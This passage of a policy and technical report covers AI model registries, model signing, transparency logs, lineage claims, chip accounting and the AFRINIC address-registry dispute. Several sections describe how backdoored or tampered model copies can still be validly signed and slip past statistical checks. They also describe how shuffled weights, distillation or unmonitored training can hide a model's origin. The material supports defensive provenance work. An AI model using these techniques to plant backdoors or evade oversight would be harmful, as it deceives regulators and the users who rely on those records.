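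It is unclear whether a federal list would replace New York's. The June draft could have overridden state laws on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Congressman Scott Peters, who backs the new bill, presents it as an alternative to fifty separate state regimes.

### When a changed model becomes a new one

Suppose a developer trains a model called Alder with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and publishes the weights. A small company downloads Alder and makes four changes:

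1. It fine-tunes Alder on legal documents, using 10²³ operations.
2. It quantises the result, storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16.
3. It merges this model with another company's fine-tuned version of Alder, combining the two sets of weights.
4. It puts the merged model behind a router, software that sends each customer's question to one of several models.

The small company now owns the fine-tuned model, though another company did nearly all its training. The 2024 proposal counts initial training together with later fine-tuning, so the small company's version exceeds the 10²⁶ threshold and apparently needs registering. But the proposal does not specify whether one company can add a version to another's model family. If it can't, the small company would have to file a full entry, including figures for training it did not do and may know little about.

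New York's law does not seem to require anyone to report this version. The law also counts the original training, so the model is still a frontier model. But a frontier developer is someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power, and the small company used only a two-thousandth of Alder's total. If Alder's own developer had made the same change, it would have to publish a new report only if the model was "substantially modified". The Act does not define this phrase and leaves large developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they decide.

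Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a company that modifies a model generally counts as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Alder, that threshold is about 6.7 × 10²⁵ operations. The small company used about 1/670 of that, so only Alder's original developer has to notify the Commission.

Quantising a model cuts its file to about a quarter of its size and changes the file's digest completely, but it leaves the number of parameters the same and needs no further training. Under the proposal, quantising would at most add a name to a family. New York and the EU would probably require nothing new. A registry that identified models by digest would treat the smaller file as a new model, even if customers noticed little difference.

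Merging shows how arbitrary a threshold can be. Averaging the two sets of weights leaves the parameter count unchanged and requires no full entry, but stacking layers from both models requires one if the count rises from 500 billion to 700 billion, a 40% increase. The merged model also has two parents, possibly in different families, and it is not obvious how to add up their training compute. Each parent's total includes the original Alder run, which a careless registrant would count twice. If that run had taken 6 × 10²⁵ operations, double counting would bring the merged model's total above 10²⁶.

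The router is easiest to register in China, where the filing covers the service that customers use, whichever models are behind it. But the company could replace a model without the public record showing the change. A registry of models could hold an accurate entry for every model behind the router, but a customer still could not tell which one had answered a question.

The FRONTIER Act would give a Commerce Department official 180 days to set criteria for substantial modifications. The bill defines these as significant changes in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature, that call for a new risk assessment. Retraining that made a model more capable but left its deployment unchanged might not qualify, unless the official decided the result was a new model.

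### The case against registration

McKernon and colleagues list many of the objections themselves, including that frequent or detailed filings could slow developers down and that the agency receiving them may lack the money to process them. They propose collecting mainly information that developers already have and letting developers group models into families. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act say it spares smaller firms because it applies only to companies with substantial AI spending, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*.

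This answer works well for New York's list of companies, since the form asks for little more than names and addresses. It is weaker for the 2024 proposal, which sets no minimum revenue and could require a full entry from the small company in the Alder example. Large developers face several sets of rules. From January 2027, New York will require them to report serious incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days and Illinois will add independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). One transparency report may satisfy both New York and California, but an incident procedure used for both states will have to meet New York's 72-hour deadline.

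A second objection is that registries can leak. McKernon and colleagues cite the 2015 breach of the US government's personnel office, which exposed 22.1 million records. They would keep the registry confidential, except for a public search page showing whether a model is registered, and would collect too little detail for anyone to copy a model. These limits would reduce the damage from a leak, but would prevent competitors and researchers from spotting false entries. The FRONTIER Act would add to the risk by gathering unredacted reports in one department. New York avoids this by leaving redacted information with the developers, although its officials will see less as a result.

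Thresholds also go out of date. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability halves every eight or nine months. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in January 2024 would take only about 4 to 6 × 10²⁴ in January 2027, too few to trigger even the EU's presumption of systemic risk. McKernon and colleagues recommend revising thresholds continually and eventually relying on tests of what models can do. The FRONTIER Act would require a review every two years, and officials would have to consider improvements in efficiency. More efficient training is a reason to lower a compute threshold, but officials could only raise the thresholds, so lowering them would require Congress to act.

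Some developers may fear that registration is a first step towards heavier control. The fear is reasonable because McKernon and colleagues list licensing and mandatory off-switches among the policies a registry could support, although they deny that registration is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation. Their proposal includes neither policy, and a government would need separate legal authority to impose them.

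A registry may be of little use without enforcement, which is the hardest objection to answer. New York's fine for failing to register is $365,000 a year, or about 0.07% of revenue for the smallest company the register covers. Infobae reported that a state spokesperson gave no details of how officials would pursue companies that did not register, but the attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would also let the US attorney general seek a court order, which a rich company would find harder to ignore than a fine.

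McKernon and colleagues propose fines based on turnover, but they would rely mainly on customers to enforce registration. Any business using a model above the thresholds would have to check that the model was registered, much as US pharmacists must check that a prescription for a controlled drug comes from a licensed prescriber. Developers would then lose sales if they did not register their models, and the government would need fewer inspectors. Each registered model would get a unique identifier, and its developer would get a digital certificate to show customers.

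Customers could confirm that a model with a given name was registered, but not that it was the model they were using. The proposal does not call for developers to file a digest of the weights. Even if it did, only a customer that had downloaded the weights could compute their digest and compare it with the one on file. A business that used the model over a network would have to trust the provider about which version it was using.

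## How a model's origin is traced

In model signing, the developer signs a list of digests covering every file in the model, so that customers who download it, or anyone else who has the files, can check them against the list. Suppose Alder, the imaginary model that its developer trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and then released, has 500 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, these fill a terabyte, which the developer divides among 200 files. A few smaller files hold the settings and the tokeniser, which splits text into tokens.

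### Signing the files

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard format for model signatures in June 2025. As Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe it, a single signature covers the whole collection of files. The developer can sign with its own long-term key or with Sigstore, a free service for signing software. With Sigstore, the steps are:

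1. Signing software computes each file's digest and writes a manifest. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, this lists the path and digest of every file.
2. The developer logs in with an existing online account.
3. Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that ties a new public key to that account.
4. The software signs the manifest with the matching private key, which the developer never needs again.
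5. Sigstore enters the signature in its public transparency log.
6. The developer publishes the signature as a separate file beside the weights, which stay unchanged.

A user who downloads Alder recomputes the digests and checks the manifest, signature, certificate and log entry. The user must also tell the software which account should have signed, because any account could produce a valid signature for its own copy of a model. Mihai Maruseac, who leads the OpenSSF group behind the format, told OpenSSF (2026) that several accounts on the model-sharing site Hugging Face offer Meta's Llama models. Only one belongs to Meta, and security researchers have uploaded malicious versions to show that users can't rely on the name alone.

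Short-lived keys are of little use to a thief, but someone who takes over the developer's account can sign as the developer. The user must also trust Sigstore and the company that runs the account. A developer that uses its own key avoids this but must guard the key for years, and its signatures may not appear in any public log.

A signature protects the files only after they are signed. Maruseac mentions interns who sabotaged other interns' work by corrupting a checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model. If an employer signed a model trained from such a checkpoint, the signature would still be valid, and users couldn't spot the damage by looking at the weights.

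### Inside a transparency log

A developer can detect a hijacked account by searching the log for signatures in its name that it did not make. This works only if the log's operator cannot secretly remove or alter an entry. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, makes such changes detectable.

In a log with eight entries, A to H, for example, the operator computes a digest of each entry, joins neighbouring digests in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats the pairing and hashing until one digest, the root, is left, then signs and publishes it. A change to any entry would change the root.

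Suppose Alder's signature is entry C. To confirm that the log contains it, a user needs only three other digests, those of D, the pair AB and the group EFGH. The user combines C's digest with D's, the result with AB's, and that result with EFGH's. If this gives the signed root, the entry is in the log. Each time the log doubles, the proof needs one more digest. Since 2²⁰ is just over a million, a proof for a log of a million entries needs about 20 digests, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. For a billion entries it needs 30 digests, or 960 bytes.

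The operator must also show, with a consistency proof, that it has only added entries since the user last looked. Suppose the user saved the root when the log held only A to D. When the log reaches eight entries, the operator sends the digest of EFGH. The user combines it with the saved root and should get the new root. If the operator has changed entry B, the result won't match the new root. The proof needs more digests when the log's size is not a power of two, but still only about 20 for a million entries.

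Neither proof stops an operator from keeping two logs. The operator could show a customer in Malaysia a log with an entry for a tampered Alder, and show Alder's developer a log without that entry. Each log could pass every check. The customer and the developer would discover the fraud only by comparing the roots they had received and finding that the operator had signed two different ones for the same number of entries.

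Independent witnesses make this comparison routine. A witness stores the last root it saw, requests a consistency proof, and signs the new root only if the proof is valid. Users reject any root that lacks enough witness signatures. With five witnesses and a minimum of three signatures, two conflicting histories would need six signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both. With a minimum of four, at least three witnesses would have to sign both. If one company or government controlled all five witnesses, the extra signatures would add no protection.

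### Who signs and who checks

Nvidia has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Kaggle, Google's site for sharing data and models, has tried a prototype in which the usual upload tools sign each model automatically, so developers have less to do, OpenSSF reports.

Adoption is harder to see on Hugging Face, which hosted about two million models in 2025, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that developers there sign commits (sets of changes to a model's files), so someone who signs a correction to Alder's description has not vouched for its weights. Sigstore's developers built their library so that sites like Hugging Face and training software like PyTorch could sign and verify models automatically, as Sigstore's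 *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains. But in July 2026, Maruseac was still asking volunteers to help add model signing to hubs, frameworks and other tools.

The checking of model signatures has lagged behind signing. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, reports that companies still have to verify signatures by hand when they put a downloaded model into service. In KServe, a widely used system for running models, the security checks usually approve a job before the weights arrive, so they never examine the weights. Kliukovkin has proposed adding a check to the component that downloads them. He found that hashing a model during the download added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, while a separate check afterwards added up to 53%. A company can therefore check a model as it arrives with almost no delay, but someone could still alter the files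 later.

*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) addresses this by checking a model every time a GPU loads it. Ordinary hashing is sequential because each step needs the result of the last. On a conventional processor, it took up to 26 seconds for GPT2-XL, which has 1.6 billion parameters. At that rate, hashing Alder would take about 50 minutes. Sentry divides the weights into 8,192-byte blocks, hashes many blocks at once on the GPU, and combines the digests in a tree like the one in a transparency log.

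With a hash function called SHA-3, Sentry was up to 269 times faster than the conventional processor. With SHA-256, for which modern processors have special instructions, it was at most 30 times faster on the same GPU. Signing the result took about 9 milliseconds. The largest model that Gan and Ghodsi tested was GPT2-XL. Alder is over 100 times bigger and would not fit on one GPU. A tree also produces a different digest from ordinary hashing, so the signer and the user must agree on the method, but it saves work when a developer changes only part of a model. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that every transformation of a model requires new measurements and a new signature, and uses trees to avoid rehashing the unchanged parts.

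Even a valid signature does not show which site supplied the copy. In *Cryptographic Registry Provenance*, McCann (2026) points out that a software package signed with Sigstore has the same signature on every registry that hosts it. He proposes that each registry add its own signature to whatever it distributes, so that a company could refuse packages from any registry it had not approved. The scheme, from a company preprint, assumes that nobody steals a registry's key.

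### The copies people run

Many people download and run a quantised copy of a model instead of the files the developer signed, and the copy's digest does not match the original's. Whoever made the copy can sign it, but Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that someone who had hidden a backdoor in it could sign it just as easily. To confirm that a copy comes from Alder, somebody else has to quantise the signed weights again and get exactly the same result.

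Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face collections of files in GGUF, a popular format for running models on one's own computer. Two had no suitable files. None of the other 198 fully recorded how the publisher had built and run the quantising software, so an outsider could not rebuild a file with certainty. The original weights and any calibration data, which the software uses to identify the weights that matter most, were available for up to 148 of them.

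The build matters because computers round numbers in different ways. Some multiply and add together and round once, while others round after each operation. If a value lies almost exactly between two numbers the format can store, this tiny difference can change which one the software stores. Liu and Tsai quantised the same weights on two types of processor with default settings and got different files for three of the four formats they tried. One compiler setting made all four match, with no clear loss of quality in the one case they measured.

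They then tried to rebuild eight published files from four models. They reproduced one using only what the publisher had disclosed. After adding the compiler setting and the publisher's exact choice of format for each part of the model, they reproduced seven on one type of processor and five on the other. Calibration data was harder to rebuild. When they recomputed it for one model from the same text, the new version changed 141 of the quantised model's 335 parts. A publisher would therefore have to supply its own calibration data and sign the digest.

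Publishers could fix most of this with little effort by signing a list of their inputs and settings. But an exact match shows only that the publisher quantised the model as stated. If Alder's original weights contain a backdoor, a faithful copy may contain it too.

### Signed claims about a model's parents

Fine-tuning is harder to check than quantising because nobody can repeat it exactly. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, argue that a matching digest therefore can't show that a model came from the process its developer describes. The developer can instead make a lineage claim, a signed statement that links a model to everything that went into it. For the small company's legal version of Alder, the claim would contain:

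- the digest of the finished model
- the digest of Alder, its parent
- the digest of the legal documents
- the version of the training code and its settings

A user could look up Alder's digest, find Alder's own claim and follow the chain back to the original data.

These chains would be especially useful after something goes wrong. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train many image generators. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, nobody could list all the models derived from it. If every developer had published a lineage claim, investigators could have searched those claims for the dataset's digest.

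OpenSSF's current format allows only one claim per signature file, so a model with a long history might need dozens of files. Maruseac's group plans to combine them in version 2. One draft puts each claim on its own line, but Maruseac acknowledges that someone could delete a line. A company could do this to hide an embarrassing parent model, so the final signature would need to cover the complete list.

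A complete list can still contain false entries. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) is designed to prevent this by having the training system write the record itself. Before each stage, such as fine-tuning, Atlas hashes the inputs and checks their records. The stage then runs in an isolated area of the processor that can attest to its own software. At the end, Atlas signs a record of the inputs, the process and the output. The record includes hashes of the inputs' records, which link the stages into a chain. A transparency log stores the signed record.

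Spoczynski and colleagues at Intel tested Atlas on two fine-tuning systems using Intel processors. One adapted the language model BERT, and the other adapted search-ranking models built on base models of about 2 billion parameters. In these preliminary tests, Atlas added less than 8% to training time. Larger models took longer to check, but saving earlier results cut the checking time by up to half.

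These results are encouraging for small companies that adapt existing models, but are little evidence of how well Atlas would work for training a model like Alder. Atlas does not yet attest GPUs or coordinate records across many machines. Tracking models made by combining others is also future work, so Atlas may not handle the merged version of Alder. Its security analysis excludes physical attacks on the hardware, which matters if a developer owns the machines and wants to deceive a regulator.

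### Linking a model to the chips that trained it

Atlas can link a fine-tuned model to an Intel processor, but a chip registry needs a record of which AI chips trained the model. The simplest evidence is the training log, which lists the chips used for each job and when they were used. The developer writes this log, so an official would want the cloud provider or building owner to confirm it.

Even an accurate log of one model's training doesn't show what else the chips did. At 40% of peak speed, training Alder would take about 140 million chip-hours on H100s, for example 50,000 chips running for 117 days. If the data centre ran those chips for 150 days, it would have used 180 million chip-hours. The remaining 40 million could perform about 5.6 × 10²⁵ operations, over five times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*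 therefore proposes "compute accounting", in which a data centre documents enough of its chips' work that the undocumented hours are too few for a prohibited training run.

Inspectors could reduce the hours they have to check by limiting how much data passes between groups of chips. In one version, 128 chips have fast connections to each other but only a slow connection to the outside. These chips could run a model that answers users' questions, but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access to the chips but would not have to read anyone's code.

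A verifier can check the training itself by repeating part of it, as Shavit proposed. Suppose Alder's developer saves 1,000 checkpoints at equal intervals. Before it learns which parts will be checked, it publishes digests of the checkpoints and a digest of the training data in the order it was used. The verifier then picks ten intervals at random and repeats the training in them. It can also regenerate the random numbers from which training is supposed to have started. If the developer secretly started from another company's model, these numbers will not match the starting weights.

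Repeating ten intervals would take 1% of the original compute, or 1.4 million chip-hours. Storing the weights from 1,000 checkpoints, at a terabyte each, would also take a petabyte, and the other data needed to resume training could multiply this several times.

Checking ten intervals, like inspecting a small sample of chips, can easily miss rare cheating. If the developer had faked 30% of the intervals, the verifier would have a 97% chance of picking at least one of them. If the developer had used forbidden data in only one interval, the chance of picking it would be 1%. The verifier also has to allow for rounding differences between machines, which a forger can exploit.

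Partial repetition is still only a proposal for a model as large as Alder. The verifier would need the developer's code, data and weights, which are among its most valuable secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests doing the work in a data centre that all parties trust, but calls this "a tall order".

With attested training, the developer would not have to give these secrets to a verifier. Each chip would sign a record of its part in the job, and the developer would attach these records to the model's lineage claim. An official could then look up chips 1001 to 1008 in the chip registry and see which model they were used to train. Recent chips already have the identity keys, but someone would still have to build a system that combines signed records from 50,000 chips and keeps working when some of them fail. Even then, a rival government might not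 be convinced, because existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

### When there is no honest record

A company that secretly builds on Alder will not publish a lineage claim, but its model may still resemble Alder closely enough to reveal the connection. If investigators have both sets of weights, they can compare the order of the units in each layer. This order is arbitrary, because shuffling the units and rearranging their connections to match does not change how a model behaves. A fine-tuned model usually keeps its parent's order, while two models that started from different random weights would put similar units in the same places only by chance.

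An investigator can turn this into a test by measuring how well the two models line up, then randomly shuffling one model's units 9,999 times and measuring again after each shuffle. If the original order lines up better than every shuffle, the chance of that happening with unrelated models is only 1 in 10,000. A company could defeat this test by shuffling the units before releasing its model. The investigator would then have to match units by how they respond to the same inputs, which can still reveal a shared parent but no longer guarantees an exact error rate.

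If the company keeps its weights private, investigators can compare only the models' answers. They put the same questions to the suspect model, Alder and several unrelated models, and check whether the suspect model's answers match Alder's unusually often. The choice of unrelated models matters because two models trained on similar data may give similar answers without sharing a parent. Developers can make a model easier to trace by training it to give an odd answer to a secret phrase. Spoczynski and colleagues suggest adding such fingerprints to Atlas records, though further training might remove them.

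Liu and Tsai measured how well statistics work on a simpler question, whether someone has tampered with a quantised copy of a known model. Scattered changes to as much as about 0.2% of the weights, or a billion weights in a model the size of Alder, could pass as ordinary rounding differences. Their test completely missed a carefully targeted change to one part of the model, so they recommend rebuilding the file exactly instead of relying on statistics.

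False alarms are a bigger problem when officials search a whole site. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* counts 191,072 links between parent and child models on Hugging Face, out of about 3.5 trillion possible pairs. A test that wrongly matched one unrelated pair in a million would produce about 3.5 million false matches, or 18 for every known link. Statistical tests therefore work better for investigating a specific accusation, where officials already have another reason to suspect the company.

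### Hidden data and distillation

Much of what a model can do may come from a source that is missing from its records. In distillation, a company collects another model's answers and trains its own model to imitate them. The company can train the new model from random weights on its own chips, so the resulting weights need not resemble the original model's. The table shows which kinds of hidden source each tracing method could reveal, inferred from how the method works.

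| Evidence | Hidden parent model | Hidden training data | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature and log entry | No | No | No |
| Attested training | Yes, if it covers the whole process | Yes, if it covers the whole process | Only if someone can tell that another model wrote the data |
| Repeating part of the training | Yes, if the verifier checks the start | Only in the parts repeated | Only if someone can tell that another model wrote the data |
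| Comparing weights | Often | No | No |
| Comparing answers | Sometimes | Rarely | Sometimes |

Attested training is the strongest of these, but a company could avoid it by doing the suspicious part of the training elsewhere. It might train on stolen medical records in an unmonitored data centre, then import the resulting model into an attested system for a final round of fine-tuning. The official record would accurately describe the fine-tuning and show a parent model with no history. A registry would need a rule for such cases, such as marking the model's origin as unknown until the company provided evidence.

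Comparing answers can suggest distillation, but a model that wasn't distilled from Alder may also sound like it, because so many of Alder's answers are on the public web. The company that runs the original model may have better evidence, such as an account that sent it millions of systematic questions. Alder's developer may not have even this, because it published the weights, so anyone can run a copy privately and collect answers without leaving a record.

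## Internet number registries and the limits of the comparison

No single government or company could keep reliable records of all the world's AI chips and models, so several bodies would have to share the work and still agree on every entry. The obvious precedent is the system for internet addresses, in which five regional registries keep one consistent record of who holds them. The United States, China and Russia all rely on this record, although almost no laws require networks to follow it. The system works largely because an address is useful only while other networks follow the record, whereas a chip works even if it isn't registered.

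### How a network gets its addresses

Any machine that others contact directly over the public internet needs a unique address. Addresses in the older format, IPv4, are 32 bits long, so there are about 4.3 billion of them (2³²). The newer format, IPv6, allows far more, but much of the internet still depends on IPv4.

In the 1980s Jon Postel, acting as the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), kept the central record of large address blocks, while a contractor looked after the smaller ones. According to APNIC's *Models of trust for the RPKI* (2023), IANA began handing blocks to regional internet registries (RIRs) in about 1993. There are now five: RIPE NCC for Europe and the Middle East, APNIC for Asia and the Pacific, ARIN mainly for North America, LACNIC for Latin America and AFRINIC for Africa. IANA is now part of ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names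 and numbers.

IANA gave the RIRs addresses in blocks of about 16.8 million. An RIR allocates smaller blocks to network operators, many of which act as local registries. An internet provider might receive 65,536 addresses and assign eight of them to a customer's office. Some countries also have a national registry between the RIR and the operators. IANA records only its own allocations. Its register shows that it gave all the addresses beginning with 210 to APNIC in June 1996, but not which of them later moved to another region.

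IANA handed out its last free IPv4 blocks in 2011. Growing networks now mostly buy addresses from organisations that have more than they need, and an RIR has to record the new holder. Vixie, who then chaired ARIN, described the rules in *Arrogance in Business Planning* (2011). A buyer had to show a near-term need for the addresses and sign a contract stating that addresses are not property. But about half of all allocated addresses dated from before the RIRs existed, and many of their holders had never signed such a contract. A chip registry that opened in 2027 would have a similar problem with chips sold before it existed.

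### One address block, from registry entry to router

Networks direct traffic using announcements from their neighbours, not the registry's records. Each network announces which addresses it can reach, and its neighbours pass this on. A network can therefore announce someone else's addresses, by mistake or on purpose, and attract traffic meant for them. The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) lets other networks check an announcement against the RIRs' records.

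A hypothetical hosting company in Johor holds the 256 addresses from 203.0.113.0 to 203.0.113.255, a block that engineers reserve for examples. Every network that announces routes has a number, and this company's is 64500.

1. APNIC enters the company in its registry as the holder of the block.
2. The company creates a key pair and sends APNIC the public key. APNIC issues a certificate that links this key to the block.
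3. With its private key, the company signs a route origin authorisation, which states that network 64500 may announce the block.
4. A network in Germany runs software that regularly downloads the certificates and authorisations. Starting from the RIRs' trust anchors, the software checks every signature. It also checks that no certificate covers addresses missing from the certificate above it.
5. The software gives the German network's routers a list of approved pairings, including this block with network 64500.
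6. A router receives an announcement of the block. If the route starts at 64500, it is valid. If it starts at 64510, it is invalid, and the router discards it if the operator has chosen to enforce the check.

If the company had signed nothing, the router would find no authorisation and would normally accept the route. Operators can therefore adopt RPKI gradually, without cutting off everyone who has not yet joined. The check covers only the network where the route starts, so an attacker could still forge a path that begins at 64500.

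Huston (2022), in *RPKI and Trust Anchors*, explains that an RPKI certificate confirms that whoever has a key also holds certain addresses. Most certificates, including a chip's factory certificate, confirm only whose key it is. A chip registry could similarly certify which chips each owner holds. The seller of a chip could then sign the transfer and the buyer countersign it, so that neither could easily deny the sale later.

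### Why each RIR's trust anchor covers every address

Each RIR publishes a trust anchor that claims the whole address space, including the addresses that the other four manage. This sounds reckless, but Huston shows that it makes transfers much simpler. If the Johor company sells its block to a company in Germany, the two RIRs have four things to do, in this order:

1. RIPE NCC issues the buyer a certificate that includes the block.
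2. APNIC issues the seller a certificate without it.
3. RIPE NCC revokes the buyer's old certificate.
4. APNIC revokes the seller's old certificate.

The block always has a valid certificate, and neither trust anchor changes. If each anchor listed only the addresses in that RIR's own registry, RIPE NCC would first have to publish a new anchor and wait, probably for days, while networks around the world collected it. A network that received the buyer's certificate before the new anchor would reject the certificate. After a second wait, APNIC could revoke the seller's certificate and publish its own reduced anchor. With many transfers happening at once, the anchors would change constantly, although they should be the most stable part of the system.

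RPKI's designers originally expected IANA to publish a single trust anchor and certify the five RIRs, but IANA's register doesn't record transfers between regions. IANA could process every transfer, but that would give it a veto, which Huston doubts the RIRs' communities would accept. Alternatively, each RIR could certify the next RIR to receive a block. A block that had moved from APNIC to RIPE NCC and then to ARIN would need a chain of certificates through all three, and APNIC would have to keep vouching for a block it no longer administered.

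Under the chosen design, any RIR can certify any address. A government that coerced one RIR could obtain a certificate for a block on another continent, and routers would have no way to determine which RIR was right. APNIC describes a proof of concept that would fix this by certifying each RIR only for its own addresses, under one new trust anchor. It uses a list that a joint process already compiles from the RIRs' daily reports of their holdings. Somebody would still have to hold the new anchor's key.

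Chip registries would face less of a dilemma. Nvidia's root key needs to cover only Nvidia's chips, since a chip never changes maker. A chip's entry might move from one national registry to another when its owner exports it, but a delay of a few days in updating the lists would do little harm, because the chip is not in use during shipping. Each national registry could therefore vouch only for the chips on its own list. If two registries claimed the same chip, a relying party would see the conflict and could investigate.

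### Where chips and models differ from addresses

An RIR can impose a strong sanction by changing its own records. If it removes a holder's entry and reassigns the addresses, other networks may refuse the old holder's routes, making the addresses useless to it. Removing a chip's entry, however, does not affect the chip, so a regulator would have to find the chip or put pressure on its owner in some other way, such as refusing a licence for the next order.

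The same difference affects competition between registries. Vixie argued that rival address registries would fail because a successful one would attract imitators, and network operators could not work with records that soon listed different holders for the same block. He suggested asking whether physics allows competition in such a system or forces people to cooperate. As chairman of an existing registry he had an interest in the answer, but he was right that two networks cannot both use one public address reliably. Physics does allow competition between chip registries. Two registries could list the same chip under different owners and the chip would run normally, so an owner could pick whichever registry asked fewer questions. Only governments, or buyers and sellers acting together, could insist on one record.

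Address holders also want to be in the registry, because an entry helps them get their routes accepted and sell addresses they no longer need. They may mislead the registry about why they need addresses or where they will use them, but they have little reason to hide that they hold them. A chip smuggler gains by staying out, so a chip registry has to look for missing entries as well as check existing ones. This is the most serious weakness in the comparison, and better cryptography would not remove it.

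Addresses are also easier to count than chips. The supply of IPv4 addresses is fixed, so the RIRs' merged list can account for the whole space, and a duplicated or missing block would stand out. One entry can cover millions of consecutive addresses, which all do the same job and never wear out. Chip makers add to the supply every week, while old chips break or are scrapped. Some chips are also far more powerful than others, so a registry can't treat them all alike. It needs an entry for each chip because owners can split up a shipment and sell the chips separately.

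Models fit the comparison worst because a company that sells a model can keep a copy that works just as well, whereas one that sells an address block has to stop using it. A registry could record who first filed a model's digest and who has a licence to use it, but it could not certify that the buyer now has the model and the seller does not, which is what an address transfer means.

Members of the public also check address records, unpaid. Operators look up each other's entries every day to trace faults, and anyone can observe which networks announce which addresses. In 2021 ARIN used routing data to examine a disputed holding of about 6.2 million African addresses. CircleID's *China and the Geopolitics of Africa’s 6.2 Million IPv4 Addresses*, a commentary that sides with the African registry, reports that ARIN concluded the overwhelming majority were in use outside Africa, with routes from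 networks in Hong Kong and the United States. The holder's supporters can examine the same data if they dispute the conclusion. Nobody outside a data centre can observe its chips in this way, and the number of chips may be a commercial or military secret. A confidential chip registry would have to pay inspectors to do this checking.

Address records are no substitute for a list of chips. An AI cluster's chips communicate mainly over private networks, and a service can put thousands of machines behind a handful of public addresses (BTW Media, 2025). Even a perfect address record would not show whether a building held 1,000 chips or 100,000. BTW Media's technical explanation is sound, but its opinions on registry policy need caution, since it describes itself as a subsidiary of LARUS, a company with a commercial interest in looser address rules.

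Network operators choose to enforce address records because a network that accepts a false route may send its own customers' traffic to the wrong place. The company that houses a smuggled chip suffers no such harm. It collects rent, while the harm falls on the government whose export controls have failed. States therefore have to compel the reporting and checking of chips, and each can do so only within its jurisdiction. Two rival governments can both use the RIRs' records without agreeing on what the internet is for, but they would find it harder to share a chip registry whose purpose, for one of them, was to keep chips from the other.

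### How scarcity and lawsuits overwhelmed AFRINIC

Even the RIRs, with willing registrants and a technical reason to cooperate, have run into serious trouble in Africa. Between 2013 and 2016 AFRINIC, a company incorporated in Mauritius, allocated 6,291,456 IPv4 addresses in four blocks to Cloud Innovation, a Seychelles company, according to *The February Case That Could End Africa’s Internet Registry*, a CircleID commentary by the consultant Emmanuel Vitus. Members pay AFRINIC fees rather than a market price for addresses, and the holding became valuable as free addresses ran out elsewhere. At an assumed price of $25 each, the addresses would be worth about $157 million, or 26 times AFRINIC's 2021 membership fee income.

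In 2021 AFRINIC moved to take the addresses back, saying that Cloud Innovation had breached its agreement. The Internet Governance Project's *ICANN fosters some not so smart ideas for AFRINIC* (2025) traces the conflict to a policy dispute over whether members may use addresses outside their region. When addresses were plentiful, a network that was refused them had to fill in another form or try elsewhere. Once they became scarce, a decision about permitted use could cost a great deal of money, which gave the losing side a strong reason to go to court.

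Much of the published criticism of AFRINIC comes from people with a stake in the outcome. According to AFRINIC, Lu Heng owns and controls Cloud Innovation. He is also the founder and chief executive of LARUS, which leases out IPv4 addresses and owns BTW Media. Lindqvist (2025), the chief executive of ICANN, urged AFRINIC's members to scrutinise their sources, referring to an outlet that Cloud Innovation's chief executive funds. ICANN and AFRINIC are now opposing Cloud Innovation in court, and some commentary defending them is just as partisan.

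Lu's main argument, which still deserves an answer, is that the RIRs decide what happens to very valuable holdings but accept almost no liability for mistakes (*When Registry Power Detaches From Liability, It Detaches From Reality*, CircleID). AFRINIC's contract caps its liability at six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater. John Curran, who has led ARIN, replied that the registries answer to their members, who elect the boards, and that an open community writes the policies. Lu objected that many who depend on a registry's decisions have no vote. *Africa Is Not a Digital Quarry*, another reply on CircleID, points out that under AFRINIC's contract, addresses are not property and may be used only for the need the applicant has shown.

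Accountability through members depends on working elections, which AFRINIC did not have for several years. Full liability could bankrupt a small non-profit registry after one bad decision, and every other member would suffer. A chip registry would face the same liability problem if its entries determined who could buy or run chips, since one mistaken entry could idle a data centre worth billions.

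The courts soon became involved in almost everything AFRINIC did. In 2021 a judge froze its bank accounts, and the court lifted the freeze four months later, according to Jeune Afrique's *La Cour suprême mauricienne lève le gel des comptes d’Afrinic*. Cloud Innovation also won an order that stopped AFRINIC from reclaiming the addresses. By November of that year, AFRINIC's *Court Cases* had 27 entries, including some for cases brought by other parties, such as the City of Cape Town. AFRINIC later went into receivership, which put a court-appointed outsider in charge.

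The receiver's attempt to restore a board in June 2025 failed. The chair of the nominations committee suspended voting after reports of irregularities, and several parties complained to the police of fraud, according to ISPA's *July 2025 AFRINIC crisis meeting* (2025). ISPA, the South African internet providers' association, was among those who objected to the vote. Two days later the receiver said that counting had continued, then annulled the election that evening. In July Cloud Innovation asked the Supreme Court of Mauritius to wind AFRINIC up and, AFRINIC said, to appoint a liquidator of Cloud Innovation's choice. A judge put the next election under the supervision of the country's Electoral Commissioner, according to AFRINIC's *Important Communiqué dated 06 September 2025* (2025), and members elected a board in September.

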